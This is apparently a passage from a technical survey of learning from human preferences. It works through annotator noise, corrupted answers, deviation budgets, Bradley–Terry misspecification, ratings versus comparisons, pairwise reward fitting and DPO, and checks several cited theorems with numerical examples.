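Compared with a safe action, a risky action gains 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2. It loses 1.2 on average, but the learner estimates a gain of 0.12 and chooses it. More answers only make this wrong estimate more precise. The learner could correct the mistake if it knew how often the person answers by tossing a coin. But the impossibility result of Wang and colleagues shows that, with few distinct outcomes, the answers may not be enough to identify the link function.

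### People who disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer option A to option B by 3 units of reward, and the other 40% prefer B by 10. If the learner pools their answers, A wins 57% of the time, as it would if a single person preferred A by 0.29. But B is better by 2.2 when rewards are averaged over people. A learner that recorded who gave each answer could estimate both groups' preferences, but it would still need a rule for weighing one group against the other, and choosing that rule is not a statistical question.

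Agreement rates are a common measure of annotator consistency. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the limits of language models, uses a kappa of about 0.65 from earlier work by Gordon and colleagues. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the two possible answers are equally common overall, a kappa of 0.65 means two people agree 82.5% of the time.

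There are at least two explanations for such a figure. Everyone might have the same preference and pick the other option by mistake 9.7% of the time, or 90.3% of people might always prefer one option and the rest the other. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking each person the same question twice, because people would contradict themselves 17.5% of the time if they made random mistakes and never if their preferences were fixed.

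Agreement also depends on how hard the questions are. If everyone has the same reward function and picks the better option 55% of the time, two people agree on only 50.5% of questions. High agreement doesn't rule out bias, since people who all overlook the same flaw will agree with each other.

Guo converts the kappa of 0.65 into an error of 0.08 to 0.12 in the Bradley–Terry win probabilities. An agreement rate can't establish that error, because a Bradley–Terry model with no error produces 82.5% agreement if the options differ by about 2.2 units of reward.

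### A share of corrupted answers

Some annotators click at random or deliberately give wrong answers. Suppose they supply a share η of all answers, and that in the worst case they always vote for the worse option. If the better option would otherwise win with probability 1/2 + Δ, it now wins with probability

(1 − η)(1/2 + Δ).

With η = 5%, a win rate of 55% falls to 52.25%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from about 600 to about 3,000. With η = 9.1%, the win rate falls to about 50%, so there is no longer a majority.

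This creates an error that no algorithm can remove. With η = 5%, the corrupt annotators can make two options equally likely to win a comparison if their rewards differ by less than about 0.105, so the learner can't tell which is better.

Some methods do better by assuming that corrupted answers are rare. According to *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) treated corrupted answers as sparse outliers and proved guarantees for when the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. A fixed 5% share of corrupted answers doesn't meet that condition.

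### A deviation budget for several sources

The same paper on multi-source preferences gives a guarantee for comparisons of whole episodes by several sources, such as annotators, experts and automatic judges. In each of K episodes, M sources independently compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source's deviation in an episode is the absolute difference between its probability of preferring the learner's trajectory and an ideal judge's probability of doing so. The theorems assume that each source's deviations over all K episodes add up to at most ω, the deviation budget.

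Regret here is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference policy, according to the ideal judge. If the learner knows the transitions and the reward is linear in d features of the trajectory, the paper's algorithm, RL-MSIP, has regret of at most

Õ( d√(K/M) + dω ).

For every algorithm, there is also a problem on which its regret is at least of order max{ √(K/M), ω }, up to logarithmic factors. The two bounds agree except for the factor of d.

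The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two actions. One beats the reference policy with probability 1/2 + ω/K, and the other with probability 1/2. Every source answers by tossing a fair coin, whichever action the learner takes. This changes each win probability by at most ω/K, which is within the budget. The learner can't tell which action is better and picks the wrong one about half the time, for a total loss of about ω/2.

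The next table shows √(K/M) + ω for K = 10,000, without constants, logarithms or d.

| Sources | ω = 0 | ω = 30 | ω = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 600 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 550 |
| 25 | 20 | 50 | 520 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 510 |

Going from 1 source to 100 reduces the total by 90% if the sources are perfect, by 69% if ω = 30, and by 15% if ω = 500. Extra sources stop helping much once ω exceeds about √(K/M). With four sources, that threshold is 50, which is an average deviation of only half a percentage point per answer. An average deviation of five points gives ω = 500.

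The budget also has to hold for every sequence of policies the learner might run, including one that repeats the most distorted comparison in every episode. If a source has a fixed bias that reaches five points on just one kind of comparison, ω is at least 500, even if that comparison is rare. If a constant share η of answers is corrupted, the budget can be up to ηK, so the average regret may never fall below about η.

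All of this describes the worst case, in which every source is biased in the same direction. If the biases were independent and centred on zero, they would partly cancel, and extra sources would help even when ω is large.

RL-MSIP limits the damage from distorted answers without trying to identify them. When it fits its model of the preferences, it gives less weight to comparisons for which the predictions of its plausible models differed widely at the time. A distorted answer to such an unfamiliar question could determine the fit by itself, without the many other answers that would balance it on a familiar question. On some problems, an algorithm that pools all the answers without allowing for bias has regret of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. For ω = 30 that is 3,000, compared with 130 or less in the table.

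If the learner doesn't know the transitions, the bound has another term, √(H²D³K), where D is the number of features that describe the transitions. More sources don't reduce this term, because they all judge the same episodes. With H = 10, D = 10 and K = 10,000 episodes, the term is about 32,000, which is more than the maximum possible regret, so the bound is uninformative in this example.

The user also has to supply an upper limit on ω. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

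### Bias on a fraction of the questions

People may judge most things well and still have a blind spot. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to measure how much harder this makes learning. A share α of all contexts is "hard". There are two possible worlds, whose reward functions differ only on the hard contexts, where the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. Using the wrong world's policy loses g in value. After n queries, according to the theorem, every learner has an expected shortfall in at least one world of at least

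(g/4) · e^(−nακ), with κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε).

Here κ measures how much one answer about a hard context reveals, and it is about 8ε² when ε is small. It is not the curvature constant.

The definition of ε is where the argument goes wrong. In the first world, an answer about a hard context favours the better action with probability 1/2 + ε. In the second, it favours the better action with probability 1/2 − ε. But the better action has changed too. With two actions, A and B, and ε = 0.1:

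| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | A | B |
| Answer favours the better action | 60% | 40% |
| Answer favours A | 60% | 60% |

The answers are the same in both worlds, so a learner cannot tell them apart, however large n is. Every learner therefore has an expected shortfall of at least g/2 in one of them. This impossibility result is stronger than the theorem's, and it is easy to prove.

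The proof uses a different model, in which answers favour A 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other. The better action then wins 60% of the time in both worlds, so the answers are noisy but unbiased. The proof establishes that learning about contexts that make up a share α of the total takes on the order of 1/(αε²) queries, but it does not cover biased feedback.

The lower limit on the shortfall shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the bound also doesn't imply that the learner needs exponentially many queries. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and g = 0.05, the formula requires only about 620 queries for a shortfall of 0.001.

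Gaikwad also proves an upper bound for a learner with an oracle that flags the hard contexts. The learner takes a majority vote on the flagged contexts and needs

log(g/η) / (2αε²)

queries for a shortfall of η. In the example this is about 3,900, but the count includes every context the learner draws. A person only has to judge the flagged ones, about 200.

The two bounds depend on α and ε in the same way, so they don't show that the oracle makes the problem easier. The learner doesn't need the oracle, because it must already know the best policy for each world to choose between them at the end of the procedure, and the hard contexts are the ones where those policies disagree.

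If the answers are the same in both worlds, flagging the hard contexts doesn't help either, because the learner still can't tell whether to trust the answers or reverse them. It needs feedback from another source, such as a judge known to favour the better action 60% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 of that judge's answers on hard contexts would be enough.

### Does a small error make ranking much harder?

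Suppose a learner ranks n items by comparing random pairs, and the items' rewards differ by at least Δ. Let γ be the largest error in any win probability when the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model replaces the true preferences. According to Guo's thesis, the learner needs on the order of n log n/Δ² comparisons if γ = 0, and at least on the order of n²/γ² for any γ > 0.

The second formula can't be right for very small γ. With n = 100 and Δ = 0.05, the first formula gives about 184,000 comparisons. If γ is one in a billion, replacing the true preferences with the fitted model would leave all 184,000 answers unchanged with a probability of at least 99.98%, so a method that works for the fitted model works almost as well for the true preferences. Yet the second formula gives 10²² comparisons, and that number grows without limit as γ shrinks.

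Neither of the thesis's two arguments for the lower bound leads to n²/γ². The appendix derives a requirement of log n/(4γ²) comparisons and then equates it with n²/γ² without justification. For n = 100 and γ = 0.08, the derived requirement is 180 comparisons, while the claimed one is about 1.6 million.

The sketch in the main text limits how much each comparison can reveal, which leads to a bound of order n²γ²/Δ² that shrinks as γ does. With Δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,300 comparisons, far below the 184,000 for a model with no error. The appendix also places the jump at γ = Δ/n, which contradicts the claim that any positive error causes it.

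In Guo's simulations, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of comparisons by a factor of about 8 with 100 items (from 1,847 to 15,329) and about 20 with 500 items (from 19,412 to 387,241). For 100 items and γ = 0.01, however, the formula n²/γ² gives 100 million comparisons, far more than the simulation used.

A model error matters most when it is large enough to reverse the majority for a pair of items. Asking about that pair more often then makes the learner more confident in the wrong order, as with the owner who finds running alarming. If the error reverses no majority, the learner can ignore the model and decide every pair by majority vote. This can take many more comparisons than fitting a correct model, but the number depends on the probability gaps, not on 1/γ.

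### Ratings or comparisons

One argument for asking people to compare options is that their numerical ratings are unreliable. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) examine this argument for single-step problems with a fixed dataset. They assume the average rating of an action is an increasing function h of its true reward. Average ratings therefore rank actions correctly, but h can distort the gaps between them. In their main example, h(r) = r² for rewards between 0 and 1, as when a harsh critic gives poor work lower marks than it deserves.

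With this bias, actions worth 0 and 0.1 receive average ratings of 0 and 0.01. Telling them apart takes 100 times as many ratings as it would without the bias. Ji and colleagues prove that even if the data cover every action equally, the expected shortfall after n ratings can be of order n^(−1/4). Halving the shortfall then takes 16 times as many ratings, instead of the usual four.

Poor coverage makes the problem worse because the noise in the model can have heavier tails than the normal distribution. An action with very few ratings may then have an extremely high average by luck. A pessimistic learner that bases its penalty only on the variance of the noise may choose this action, and the learner's expected shortfall may stay large however big the dataset is.

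For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the shortfall shrinks like n^(−1/2). However, Ji and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes comparisons have no bias. The bound also has a constant that grows like e^(R√(SA)) for rewards between 0 and R. This constant is about 22,000 for R = 1 and SA = 100, so the faster n^(−1/2) rate may only be an advantage for enormous datasets.

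To evaluate ratings and comparisons fairly, they apply the same bias, h, to both. In the biased Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers a to b with probability σ( h(r(a)) − h(r(b)) ). For a problem with two actions, they prove that the number of ratings needed is less than σ_r²/4 times the number of comparisons, where σ_r² measures the noise in the ratings, so fewer ratings than comparisons are needed whenever σ_r² is at most 4.

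The constant seems too favourable to ratings. When two options are close, a direct calculation gives a ratio of about σ_r². But ratings between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so they still need at most about a quarter as many answers as comparisons do. This makes sense because a rating measures how good an option is, while a comparison gives only one bit.

The case for comparisons therefore depends on whether people are less biased when they compare than when they rate. Ji and colleagues think they probably are, because comparison-based methods have worked well in practice. This evidence is indirect, since those methods could have succeeded for other reasons.

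### Errors that cancel

Comparisons remove any error that affects both options equally. If a rater gives low scores to every answer on a difficult topic, the difference between two answers on that topic is still correct.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for numerical scores. It assumes that the true reward is f(x, a) + b(x), where x is the prompt and a is the response. The learner's class of reward functions contains f but may not be able to represent b. Since b is the same for every response to a prompt, it doesn't affect which response is best. A pointwise method fits the scores, while a pairwise method fits the differences between scores for the same prompt.

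Suppose the learner predicts scores from the length of a response:

| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 9 |
| Easy | 4 | 8 |
| Hard | 1 | 3 |
| Hard | 2 | 2 |

A straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 2.2 points per unit of length, so a pointwise learner rates long responses higher. But for each prompt, the longer response scores 1 point lower. A pairwise learner learns this because it compares responses to the same prompt, which cancels the difference between prompts.

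For a finite class of reward functions, Lee and colleagues prove that the pairwise method's error goes to zero as the number of prompts grows. Their bound for the pointwise method includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data, equal to twice the squared distance between the true reward and the nearest function in the class. They also construct a problem on which the pointwise method chooses a worse policy while the pairwise method almost always finds the best one. In both bounds, some of the error depends only on the number of prompts, so collecting more responses to the same prompts can't eliminate it.

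For linear rewards, neither method is always better. The pairwise method needs responses to the same prompt that differ in important features. In one simulation, each prompt had eight responses, and a response had the less common value of the important feature only 2% of the time. At that rate, only about 15% of prompts have responses with both values, and the pairwise method learns nothing about that feature from the rest. The pointwise method can also learn from differences between prompts. It had lower regret when b was zero, but the pairwise method did better once b was large enough.

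Lee and colleagues also trained linear scoring functions on a language model's internal representations, using 800 prompts. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the pairwise method had lower average regret for all three sources of scores. With 512 responses, it reduced average regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The scores came from other reward models, so the experiment doesn't test how much human ratings vary from prompt to prompt. The theorems also cover squared errors on numerical scores, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

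Taking differences cancels only what affects both options equally. The harsh critic's distortion and the owner's dislike of running remain, because they affect one option more than the other.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the closed form of the regularized optimum in reverse and treats

β · log( π(a)/π₀(a) )

as the reward for response a, with the reference policy π₀ and penalty strength β as before. It then adjusts the policy π until these rewards fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The policies that the learner can represent therefore determine which reward functions it can fit.

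Guo argues that errors in the Bradley–Terry model harm DPO more than a method with a separate reward model. If the win probabilities are off by γ, Guo puts DPO's shortfall at order γ or more, and the other method's at order γ² or less, provided the reward class contains a function within about γ² of the true reward. But a separate reward model is usually trained by fitting the same Bradley–Terry formula to the same answers. In the earlier example of a person who tosses a coin for one answer in ten, both methods estimate a difference of 10 as 2.94. A larger reward model only fits the distorted win rates more closely. Even if the class contains the true reward, nothing in the fitting procedure favors it.

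In Guo's simulations with γ = 0.1, a large separate reward model achieved a higher reward than DPO (0.886 versus 0.824). With no error in the model, the two were almost equal. The theorem's argument doesn't explain this difference, which may come from how the two methods behave with limited data.

DPO can go wrong for a different reason if the policy can't represent the right behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot's policy doesn't take the weather into account. The courtyard route is better than the corridor by 1 on dry days and worse by 2 on wet days. Half of all days are wet, so the corridor is better by 0.5 on average. But 90% of the comparisons in the dataset come from dry days, so the courtyard wins 67% of them, and DPO fits a single difference of 0.71 in favour of the courtyard.

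A separate reward model that takes the weather into account learns the differences of 1 and −2. The learner can then average them over the days the robot will face and choose the corridor. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that picks each route half the time, DPO's policy takes the courtyard 80% of the time, while the policy based on the separate reward model takes it 27%. More comparisons from the same dataset wouldn't change either figure.

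The separate reward model loses this advantage if it also ignores the weather, since it then fits the same difference of 0.71. Collecting data on equal numbers of wet and dry days would help both methods. The courtyard would then win only 43% of comparisons, so even a learner that ignored the weather would prefer the corridor.
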